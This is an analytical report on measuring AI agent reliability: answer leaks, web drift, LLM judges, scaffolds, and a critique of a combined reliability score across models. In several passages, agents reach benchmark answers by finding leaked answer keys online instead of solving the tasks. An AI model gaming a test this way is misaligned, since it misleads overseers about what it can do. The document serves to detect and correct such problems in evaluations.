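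Language models can find some of these faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) tested an automated audit of agents' run records against 21 faults that a benchmark's maintainers had already fixed independently. The audit found 14 of them, or 17 if partial matches count. It could help people decide which tasks to check, but an audit that finds no faults wouldn't prove that the answer key is correct.

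### Answers that agents can look up

A benchmark can also make agents look better than they are if its answers are on the web. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent found the reference answer instead of working it out. The agents found these answers in research papers or in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

GAIA has the same weakness, since the answers to its validation questions are public. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of a commercial office agent, acknowledges that an agent with web search could retrieve them. The study used a script to check its run records for such retrievals and calculated a conservative upper limit on how much they could have affected the score. The Princeton team instead blocked common sites that host the answers.

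Anthropic found a similar problem with BrowseComp. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic says that some runs reached answers in unintended ways, including through leaks. It reports the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it corrected both models' scores after improving its detection.

| Model and set-up | First score | Corrected score | Answers flagged | Correction |
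|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | Marked wrong |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | Ran again without the leaks; 8 still right |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | Marked wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | Ran again without the leaks; 5 still right |

Each correction was smaller than one percentage point. But for the single agents, the table covers only the cases Anthropic's original detection missed, so the problem was larger before filtering.

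The repeated runs also show that a leaked answer doesn't always change the result. In 13 of the 22 cases, the agents found the right answer without the leak. Marking every flagged answer wrong therefore probably lowers the score too much, while ignoring the leaks leaves it too high. Running the affected questions again is fairer but costs more.

Leaked answers can raise several reliability scores at once. An agent that finds the published answer in every run will look accurate and consistent, and its high confidence will seem justified. These scores would not hold for questions whose answers haven't been published.

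Outsiders can detect such lookups only if they can see what the agent did. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) studied the problem on six sets of medical questions. It used Tongyi Deep Research for its main experiments, partly because that agent shows its queries, the pages it visits and its reasoning. Many commercial agents show users much less.

Scaffolds can also leak answers. One scaffold in τ-bench's official software gave agents worked examples, some of which were tasks from the test. The Princeton team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded all of that scaffold's results.

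### Grading against a web that changes

Some tasks have no permanent right answer. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 77 everyday tasks on the live web, such as finding a backpack for under $75 or a studio to rent. Many products or flats could satisfy each request, so the benchmark uses criteria for success instead of a single answer. Software checks the arithmetic and the format, and a language model compares the agent's claims with the current versions of the pages the agent cited. The model then scores each part of the work from 1 to 5. The work passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3.

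The team graded one fixed set of agent outputs three times. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days, as prices, review counts and availability on the cited pages changed. When the team reran three agents 30 days later and graded the new outputs promptly, scores did not systematically decline and the agents ranked in the same order.

A delay in grading can make an agent look worse than a rival whose work was graded on time. The lower score is still useful to someone who plans to act on a month-old recommendation, but it doesn't show that the recommendation was wrong when the agent made it.

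Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests over time to see whether performance lasts as the world changes. For live tasks, this requires both new runs and new grading, since otherwise the test measures how quickly the web pages change.

*EverydayBench* also discarded any attempt interrupted by a timeout or crash and repeated it until one run finished cleanly. This keeps technical faults out of the comparison between models, but it means the published pass rates, the best of which is 54.55%, leave out failures that users have to deal with.

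### What a fixed set of documents gains and loses

To build the fixed collection of documents for BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question and its answer and asked it to find pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing evidence. To make the search harder, the team added pages that came up in searches for parts of each question but didn't contain the evidence.

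With this collection, the same query to the same search tool should return the same documents every time, so differences between runs come from the agent and the computers it runs on. Researchers can also see whether an agent failed to find the evidence or found it and reasoned badly. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly with keyword search and 93.5% when it had all the supporting documents, so its main problem was finding the evidence.

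But the process removed a third of the original questions. The model failed to provide usable evidence for 124 of the 1,266, and the team dropped another 137 because it couldn't download at least one of the pages. Human checks eliminated another 175. The remaining 830 questions rely on pages that are easier to find and download than web pages in general, so they may be easier for agents too.

The collection is also tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding more than nine million general web documents. This made the collection almost a hundred times its original size, not ten times as they state. With the best search tool, accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% for Qwen3-32B and from 10.4% to 8.3% for Search-R1. They conclude that the smaller collection is adequate for comparing agents. However, they tested two weak models that typically searched fewer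 than twice per question, so the results are little evidence of how a strong agent would perform.

Later collections are much larger. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of BrowseComp-Plus with about 553 million web documents, gathered independently of the benchmark. It keeps only questions for which the documents support every step of the reasoning.

Even a large fixed collection of web pages doesn't test whether an agent can handle dead links, blocked pages or current prices. A test on the live web includes all of these but can't be repeated under the same conditions. Running the same agent several times in both settings would show how much of its inconsistency comes from the web.

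### How far to trust an LLM judge

GAIA's program always gives the same mark to the same answer, but an LLM judge may not. Huang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.4, with two people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The version they used gives partial credit for near misses.

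| What the judge assessed | Judge and people | Between the two people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a cited page supports a claim (90 cases) | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Quality of one part of the work (72 cases) | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The automated judge was about as good as a second person at assessing quality, but somewhat worse at checking sources. The people didn't agree perfectly with each other, so better software alone can't remove all the uncertainty from such grades.

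The judge's scores were consistent across repeated gradings. When it graded the same 77 outputs five times, the average score ranged only from 85.5% to 86.3%. The team also compared it with two simpler judges on 50 other outputs, with each judge grading every output five times. Scores for the same output had an average standard deviation of 1.4 points with the full judge, 2.6 points with a judge that had only the scoring guide, and 4.5 points with one that used a single general prompt.

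The choice of judge mattered much more than this random variation. The full judge gave those 50 outputs an average score of 50%, while the judge with only the scoring guide gave them 67%. A consistent judge can still be too strict or too lenient. Some evidence supports the stricter judge here, since it detected 91% of the errors the team planted, more than the simpler judges did.

Random errors by a judge can make a steady agent look erratic. If the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability *e* on each run, independently of the other runs, the agent's true outcome consistency is multiplied by:

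(1 − 2*e*)²

If the judge makes random errors on 5% of outputs, an agent that succeeds every time would have a measured consistency of 0.81 instead of 1. If the judge instead makes the same mistake every time it sees a particular answer, the effect is like that of a wrong answer key, and the agent can look perfectly consistent. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of error by having the judge grade some of the same outputs again.

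### Scaffolds and reasoning effort

The software behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* records every call to a model and tracks the cost. The project used it for 21,730 runs with nine models and several scaffolds on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total.

Changing the scaffold often changed which model did best. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, Claude models were more accurate with the Browser-Use scaffold, and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 to test, compared with $171 for GPT-5 with SeeAct, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

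*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of the leaderboard's results to estimate how consistent the ranking of models is across scaffolds. On a scale from 0 (two scaffolds give unrelated rankings) to 1 (they give the same ranking), the estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. The estimates are imprecise because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds. For Online Mind2Web, the plausible range is almost 0 to 0.58.

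Adding more tasks doesn't solve this problem. Even with an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models can't exceed:

*V* / (*V* + *W*/*s*)

Here *V* is the variance from lasting differences between models, *W* is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and *s* is the number of scaffolds. If *V* and *W* are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.83 with five. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks.

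Rankings of complete agents, each with its own scaffold, are much more dependable, at 0.94 or higher. The Princeton reliability scores are therefore best read as scores for a model in one scaffold. Hardy and colleagues studied whether agents solved tasks, so their results don't show how much a new scaffold would change the scores for consistency or calibration.

Some comparisons of scaffolds also change the reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-6 Sol passed 39.0% of tasks at high effort in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 32.5% at medium effort in another scaffold, Qwen Code. At medium effort in Codex, it passed only 28.6%, which is three fewer of the 77 tasks than in Qwen Code. That difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the claim that Codex is the better scaffold for this model.

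More reasoning effort doesn't always improve accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared lower and higher effort settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and accuracy was the same or lower with higher effort in 21 of them. The paper's summary says that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but this overstates the result because the 21 include ties. If effort had no effect, about half of the comparisons would come out the same or lower by chance.

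On BrowseComp-Plus, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 25% at low effort to 43% at high effort. Its searches per question rose from about 2 to 18, so much of the gain probably came from searching more. On *EverydayBench*, GPT-6 Sol passed 29.9% of tasks at the lowest effort setting and 45.5% at the highest, though its score dipped at two of the settings in between.

The set-up can also cause failures directly. In the leaderboard's records for three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Instructions sometimes conflicted too. AssistantBench tells agents to leave the answer blank if they can't find the information, but the scaffold told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents therefore explained why they weren't answering, and the grader marked the explanation wrong.

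### What a reliability result should report

A reader needs at least the following information to interpret a reliability score:

- The number of runs per task, and what the researchers did with runs that crashed or timed out.
- The dates of the runs and of the grading. Model providers sometimes replace a model without changing its name, so the date matters even for tasks whose answers never change.
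- The scaffold and its version, including the tools, time limits and reasoning effort. If the researchers reached the model through a reseller, they should name it, because resellers may serve a compressed version.
- The grader and its instructions, how often it agreed with people on a sample, and which tasks the researchers corrected or removed.
- Who or what checked the logs, how many runs they covered, and how many results changed.

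Kirgis and colleagues recommend storing what the grader received, its scoring rules and its decision in the same log as the agent's answer. Someone who doubts a result can then check, without another run, whether the agent, the grader or the answer key was at fault. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) likewise uses logs to check that an evaluation worked as intended.

The check should include successful runs. Reading only the failures can reveal wrong answer keys and crashed browsers, but not leaked answers, because the grader counts runs that use them as successes.

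## The combined score, its link to accuracy, and the trend across models

Rabanser and colleagues combine most of their measures into one reliability score from 0 to 1 and use it to compare models released over about two years. They conclude that accuracy has risen much faster than reliability. Confidence in that conclusion should depend on how the score works and how much it indirectly measures accuracy.

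### Building the score

The overall score is a plain average of three parts:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency is the average of three scores, for outcomes, paths and resources. The path score is the average of one score for the mix of actions and one for their order. Robustness is the average of the scores for faults, formats and paraphrases. Predictability is the Brier measure alone, so that measure makes up a third of the total score, as much as the three robustness tests combined. The total score does not include safety.

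Princeton University gives these figures for Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench:

| Part | What goes into it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes 0.761, paths 0.687, resources 0.783 | 0.743 |
| Predictability | Brier measure 0.380 | 0.380 |
| Robustness | Faults 1.000, formats 0.938, paraphrases 1.000 | 0.979 |
| Overall | Average of the three parts | 0.70 |

Haiku scored 0.70 even though it completed only 20.5% of its attempts and ranked 14th of 15 agents. It is fairly consistent because it usually fails, and robust because its accuracy is already too low to fall much. Only the predictability score shows a serious problem. Without it, Haiku would average 0.86 and GPT-5.5 0.91, although GPT-5.5 completes almost four times as many attempts.

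A useless agent could have an overall reliability close to 1, higher than that of any real agent. For example, an agent could answer "3" to every GAIA question, never use a tool, and always report 0% confidence. It would do the same thing on every run, so its consistency would be close to 1. Rewording and tool faults wouldn't affect it, so its robustness would be 1. If 3 were the right answer to one of the 165 questions, its confidence would be wrong only on that question, so its predictability would be 0.99.

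Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could game reliability scores, which they intend to supplement accuracy. The scores also have no natural zero. The 15 agents scored between 0.69 and 0.85 on GAIA, so a score of 0.70 is near the bottom of the observed range.

### What accuracy settles in advance

Rabanser and colleagues describe their twelve measures as independent of accuracy. For outcome consistency, this is only partly true. If *p* is an agent's success rate on a task and *a* is its accuracy, which is the average of *p* over all tasks, then:

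average of (2*p* − 1)² = (2*a* − 1)² + 4 × variance of *p* across tasks

A variance can't be negative, so outcome consistency can't fall below (2*a* − 1)². It reaches that minimum when the agent has the same chance of success on every task, and it reaches 1 when the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task.

The Brier measure also depends on accuracy, since an agent that always states its own average accuracy scores 1 − *a*(1 − *a*).

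| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Brier measure if confidence always equals accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 97% | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Both columns are symmetrical around 50% accuracy, so an agent with 10% accuracy has the same figures as one with 90%. The bias from using only five runs raises the lowest outcome consistency further. At 90% accuracy, an agent with the same chance of success on every task would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64.

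According to an appendix to the paper, the consistency measure divides by the largest variance possible at a given accuracy, which would separate it from accuracy. The corrected formula instead divides by 1/4, the largest variance possible across all accuracies. Rescaling the score so that its minimum at a given accuracy becomes 0 and its maximum stays 1 would do what the appendix describes. The result is the intraclass correlation coefficient used earlier to compare agents on GAIA.

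The choice of consistency measure affects the comparison between weak and strong agents. A correlation of 0 means two measures have no linear relationship, and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Across the 15 agents in Princeton University's GAIA results, the correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency is about 0.3. It is about 0.5 when consistency is measured with the intraclass coefficient, corrected for the number of runs. Weak agents get credit for failing every time under the published measure, which hides part of the strong agents' advantage. Both correlations are rough because they are based on only 15 agents.

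Robustness has no such minimum. An agent with 95% accuracy could lose almost none or almost all of it when questions are reworded, so this part of the score depends least on accuracy, apart from the noise and the cap at 1. The formulas for paths don't contain accuracy either, but Princeton's software compares only successful runs. A weak agent's path score therefore comes mostly from the easy tasks it can solve, where paths may have less room to vary, while a strong agent's also covers long and difficult tasks.

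### Always 90% confident

Real agents seldom state their average accuracy. On τ-bench they are nearly all over-confident, which ties predictability to accuracy much more closely. If an agent states 90% confidence every time, its Brier measure is:

1 − 0.01*a* − 0.81(1 − *a*) = 0.19 + 0.8*a*

The table compares this formula with the predictability scores on τ-bench that Princeton University publishes for the seven models discussed earlier.

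| Model | Accuracy on τ-bench | Published predictability | If confidence were always 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Six of the seven predictability scores on τ-bench are within 0.03 of what the formula gives from accuracy alone. Rabanser and colleagues list predictability on τ-bench as one of the few measures that clearly improved over time, but that improvement mostly reflects the gain in accuracy.

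GAIA is different because some agents there did adjust their confidence. GPT-5.2 scored 0.78 for predictability at 33.2% accuracy, whereas the formula gives 0.46.

The overall reliability scores show the same contrast. Their correlation with accuracy is 0.76 on GAIA and about 0.9 on τ-bench, where some scores have to be derived from Princeton University's averages over the two benchmarks. Based on the squared correlations, a linear fit on accuracy would account for a little under 60% of the variance in reliability on GAIA and more than 80% on τ-bench.

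### Agents with equal accuracy

On GAIA, reliability still varies substantially among agents with similar accuracy. Four of the 15 agents solved between 30.8% and 34.4% of the questions, and their reliability scores were 0.72, 0.72, 0.76 and 0.79. That spread is almost half the spread among all 15 agents. Their outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.73 and their paraphrase scores from 0.71 to 1.00. These measures would help a buyer choose among the four agents much more than accuracy would.

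Comparing agents at equal accuracy shows whether a newer model is more reliable than an older one that gets as many tasks right, which the overall trend leaves unclear. But few pairs match, because new models are usually more accurate. Giving the stronger agent harder tasks would equalize accuracy, but the two agents would then be tested on different tasks.

Another way is to compare each agent with a simple baseline of the same accuracy. For predictability, the adjusted score would be:

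1 − Brier penalty / [*a*(1 − *a*)]

The adjusted score is 0 for an agent that always states its own accuracy as its confidence, positive if the agent's confidence is more useful than that, and negative if it is less useful. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash have the same published predictability on GAIA, 0.80, but Gemini reached it by being right more often. After the adjustment, GPT-5.5 scores about 0.14 and Gemini about −0.21.

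### Two years of releases

The paper's main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while reliability improved only a little. The team reports moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. AI as Normal Technology had described the same pattern over 18 months in its account of the preprint, with little difference between the three providers. After adding the 2026 models, Princeton University reported that accuracy had jumped again but reliability had not kept pace.

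These are the scores for the seven models:

| Model | Released | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.69 | 20.5% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.72 | 60.3% | 0.81 |
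| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

The reliability of Google's Flash model rose from 0.74 to 0.84 on GAIA in 13 months, and the gain from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash is about the same on both benchmarks, so "barely any" improvement is hard to see in this selection. The trend across all 15 agents is flatter on GAIA because several weak agents already had high reliability scores on it. One agent that solved only 25.7% of the questions has a reliability of 0.82, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. On τ-bench, the three least accurate agents all have reliability scores of about 0.70 or less.

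It is also unclear how large an improvement a 0.15 rise in reliability is. Accuracy can range from 0% to 100%, but none of the 15 agents scores below 0.69 for reliability on GAIA, so comparing the slopes of the two lines on a chart is unfair. It is somewhat fairer to compare how far each score falls short of perfect. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the failure rate on GAIA fell by about three quarters, from 87% to 21%, while the shortfall in reliability fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16. By this measure, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than the charts suggest.

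Splitting the gains into parts supports the team's conclusion in another way. This is how much each part added to the overall score between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5:

| | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Predictability | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Robustness | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Overall reliability | +0.10 | +0.18 |

Most of the gain on τ-bench came from predictability, and an agent that always stated 90% confidence would have gained just as much from the rise in accuracy. On GAIA, an agent that always stated 75% confidence would have scored 0.50 at Haiku's accuracy and 0.75 at GPT-5.5's. This increase of 0.25 is about four-fifths of the published improvement in predictability. The claim that the measures are independent of accuracy is therefore too strong, but the claim that little else has improved seems sound for these two models.

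Princeton University's overview says that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. For GPT-5.5, this doesn't match the scores above, which rise from 0.72 for GPT-5.2 to 0.79. The team also tested GPT-5.2 with a medium reasoning setting, and may have been comparing GPT-5.5 with that version. The rise is partly due to GPT-5.2's unexplained score of 0.62 under tool faults. With a perfect fault score, its total would have been 0.76.

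The agents that appear to be Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 score 0.85 and 0.84, which fits the overview. But the two models differ greatly on two measures. The newer model's paraphrase score is 0.96, up from 0.77, and its predictability is 0.73, down from 0.84, because it was under-confident. A company that gets requests in many wordings and never looks at the confidence scores would find the newer model clearly more reliable.

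Small differences on τ-bench are less informative because it has only 26 tasks. If these are treated as a sample of customers' requests, GPT-5.5's accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. An error of that size changes the overall score by about 0.02 through the Brier measure alone, which is most of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Google's best models.

An agent's rank also depends on the kind of task. GPT-5.5 is second of 15 on τ-bench and eighth on GAIA. According to its *Agent* page, its consistency is 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, while its robustness is nearly the same on both.

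### Size, reasoning and difficulty

Rabanser and colleagues sort the models into efficient (small and cheap), frontier and reasoning models. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with size, but consistency often gets worse. *Key Findings* concludes that making models bigger won't solve the problem by itself.

Google's models allow a closer look, because the company released a cheaper Flash model within a few months of each Pro model. In outcome consistency, the Flash model equalled or beat the Pro model in all four comparisons:

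| | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 on GAIA | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 on τ-bench | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro on GAIA | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro on τ-bench | 0.86 | 0.79 |

In Princeton University's figures, the Pro models had a higher combined consistency score than the Flash models in three of four comparisons and a lower one in the fourth. They were at least as steady in their use of resources in all four. Size may not explain these differences. The team classed both Pro models as reasoning models, which ran with their providers' default randomness, and both Flash models as efficient ones, which should have run at temperature zero.

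Reasoning models were generally more reliable than non-reasoning models, though their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy. They showed no significant advantage in predictability on GAIA or in consistency on τ-bench. These averages don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of model age, since four of the nine non-reasoning models date from 2024, compared with one of the six reasoning models. The cleanest comparison is between GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning, because it is the only model tested both ways.

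Every model was less accurate on harder GAIA questions, and the gap between strong and weak agents was widest at Level 3. Calibration and discrimination also got modestly worse, with large differences between models. This makes confidence less useful for catching mistakes on hard questions, where most mistakes happen.

Robustness showed no clear link with difficulty, apart from some variation in the paraphrase scores. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that it depends more on a model's design or training than on how well it reasons about a particular task. The tool-fault scores are thin evidence for this. If the injector recovers from most faults before the agent sees them, as the published procedure implies, these scores would stay high at every level whether or not the suggestion is right.

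### Would better models be reliable anyway?

One objection to measuring reliability separately from accuracy is that it is redundant. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. If models keep improving, they should become reliable without anyone measuring reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds when accuracy is perfect, and they compare it with fairness, since a classifier that makes no errors can't make more of them for one group than another. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. In the meantime, developers can more easily fix an agent that always fails on the same tasks than one that fails at random.

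The table of minimum scores shows how far the objection applies below 100% accuracy. At 92.2%, the top score on BrowseComp in October 2026, outcome consistency can still range from 0.71 to 1. At 99%, it can only range from 0.96 to 1, and an agent can score 0.99 for predictability without being able to identify any of its own mistakes. Consistency and predictability, as the team measures them, therefore add less and less information as accuracy approaches 100%. Robustness doesn't have this limitation, because an agent with a perfect score on the original wording can still make mistakes on a paraphrase.

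The reply about harder benchmarks is weaker than it looks, because a harder benchmark doesn't make users' tasks, such as an airline's refund requests, any harder. A company with a stable set of tasks may eventually be able to learn most of what it needs to know from accuracy, though it may never reach that point if it gives its agents harder work each year.

An agent that is right 99% of the time still makes about 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 requests. It matters a great deal whether those mistakes come from one recognizable type of request or are scattered at random, but the consistency score would be nearly the same in both cases.

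The GAIA results also show that reliability does not always rise with accuracy. GPT-5.5 solved 10 percentage points more of the questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its outcome consistency was lower, at 0.60 compared with 0.73.

### Equal weights and overlapping measures

PREreview, a website for public reviews of preprints, hosts an outside review of the paper's earlier version, which covered 14 models. The reviewer strongly recommends the work but questions the single score, because equal weights are only a default and the paper gives companies no guidance on choosing others. A bank would care more about harm and broken rules than about varying costs, while a research assistant's users might have the opposite priorities. The reviewer suggests a guide for choosing weights based on the stakes of the work, whether the agent's actions can be reversed, and whether a person supervises it.

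The choice of weights can change which model ranks higher. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.79 to 0.78 under equal weights. If consistency counts for half and the other two parts for a quarter each, Gemini 2.5 Pro wins by about 0.77 to 0.74. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to look at the individual measures that matter to them. They also suggest that companies set minimum levels for consistency and safety before deploying an agent, which avoids the need to choose weights.

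PREreview's reviewer also asks whether the measures overlap. If consistent agents also tend to be well calibrated, the total counts one underlying quality twice, and the paper has no analysis of this. The published GAIA scores allow a rough one:

| Pair of scores on GAIA | Correlation across 15 agents |
|---|---|
| Consistency and predictability | 0.13 |
| Predictability and robustness | 0.14 |
| Consistency and robustness | 0.40 |
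| Mix of actions and order of actions | 0.93 |

The three main parts of the combined score mostly measure different things on GAIA. The two path measures are nearly duplicates, but the formula averages them first, so their overlap has little effect on the combined score. On τ-bench, the correlation between consistency and predictability is about 0.6, and both rise with accuracy, so the reviewer's worry is more justified there.

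The review also notes that a prompt's wording can change the confidence a model reports. Since predictability makes up a third of the score, a different confidence prompt could change the overall ranking even if the agents work the same way.

### Whether errors become more random

As agents get better, the mistakes that remain could be mostly systematic, with the agent failing the same tasks every time, or mostly random. An agent's error rate splits exactly into these two parts:

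1 − *a* = average of (1 − *p*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

The first average is the systematic part. It is large when the agent nearly always fails certain tasks. The second is the random part, which comes from tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. After a correction for the number of runs, the GAIA scores imply the following:

| Model | Error rate | Random share of errors |
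|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37% | 34% |

Random errors make up a larger share of the newer models' errors, partly because this share mathematically cannot exceed an agent's accuracy, which is only 12.9% for Haiku. Running an agent several times and taking a majority vote can remove many random errors but not systematic ones, so repeated runs could help GPT-5.5 but could hardly help Haiku.

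As GAIA questions got harder, outcome consistency rose for some models and fell for others. GPT-4o's low intraclass correlation coefficient on Level 3 questions is the clearest sign of growing randomness.

The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given chance of success. METR measures length by how long the task would take a skilled person. The news site AIgazine reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes on software tasks, and that success declined gradually as tasks got longer.

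If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon, or about 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. A much shorter 80% horizon would mean that even some short tasks are too hard for the agent, so length alone doesn't explain its failures.

Neither horizon shows whether the failures are random. At the 50% horizon, an agent might solve half of the tasks every time and never solve the rest, or it might have a 50% chance on each one. Telling these cases apart requires running the same long task repeatedly, and each run may last for hours.

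### Models released since the tests

The newest model in the Princeton results is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, and the team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 are more recent, so the results don't show whether they follow the two-year trend. Google DeepMind's exam includes repeated runs of these three models, but only on single questions without tools.

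For agents, the closest evidence comes from ShellBench, the test of everyday tasks with files and emails. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts there and passed all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of passing, it would have passed all three on about 24% of tasks. Its successes were therefore concentrated on tasks it could pass repeatedly, although it still failed at least once on about half of all tasks.

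OpenRouter continuously reruns the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, to check whether the companies that host a model deliver the same quality. The *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, which appears to be a copy of its results, lists these scores:

| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.9% | 2.6 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.2% | 1.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 2.1 points |
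| Gemini 4 Argon | 78.7% | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.7% | 2.5 points |

The accuracies are too close to rank the models with confidence. The standard deviations measure how much the score for the whole benchmark varies, which is related to consistency on each task but not the same. If each run attempts 50 tasks once, the number in the original airline benchmark, and the standard deviation is between such runs, outcome consistency would be about 0.86 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.97 for Claude Fable 5.1. For comparison, Princeton University gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.83 on the corrected τ-bench tasks. Allowing for five runs per task lowers this to about 0.79, or to 0.74 if there were only three, as the published figures suggest.

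That would be a real improvement in consistency at almost the same accuracy, which was mostly absent in the older models. But the tasks and the scaffold may differ, and a standard deviation from a handful of runs can easily be off by half. Publishing the result of every attempt at every task would show whether consistency improved, without any new runs.
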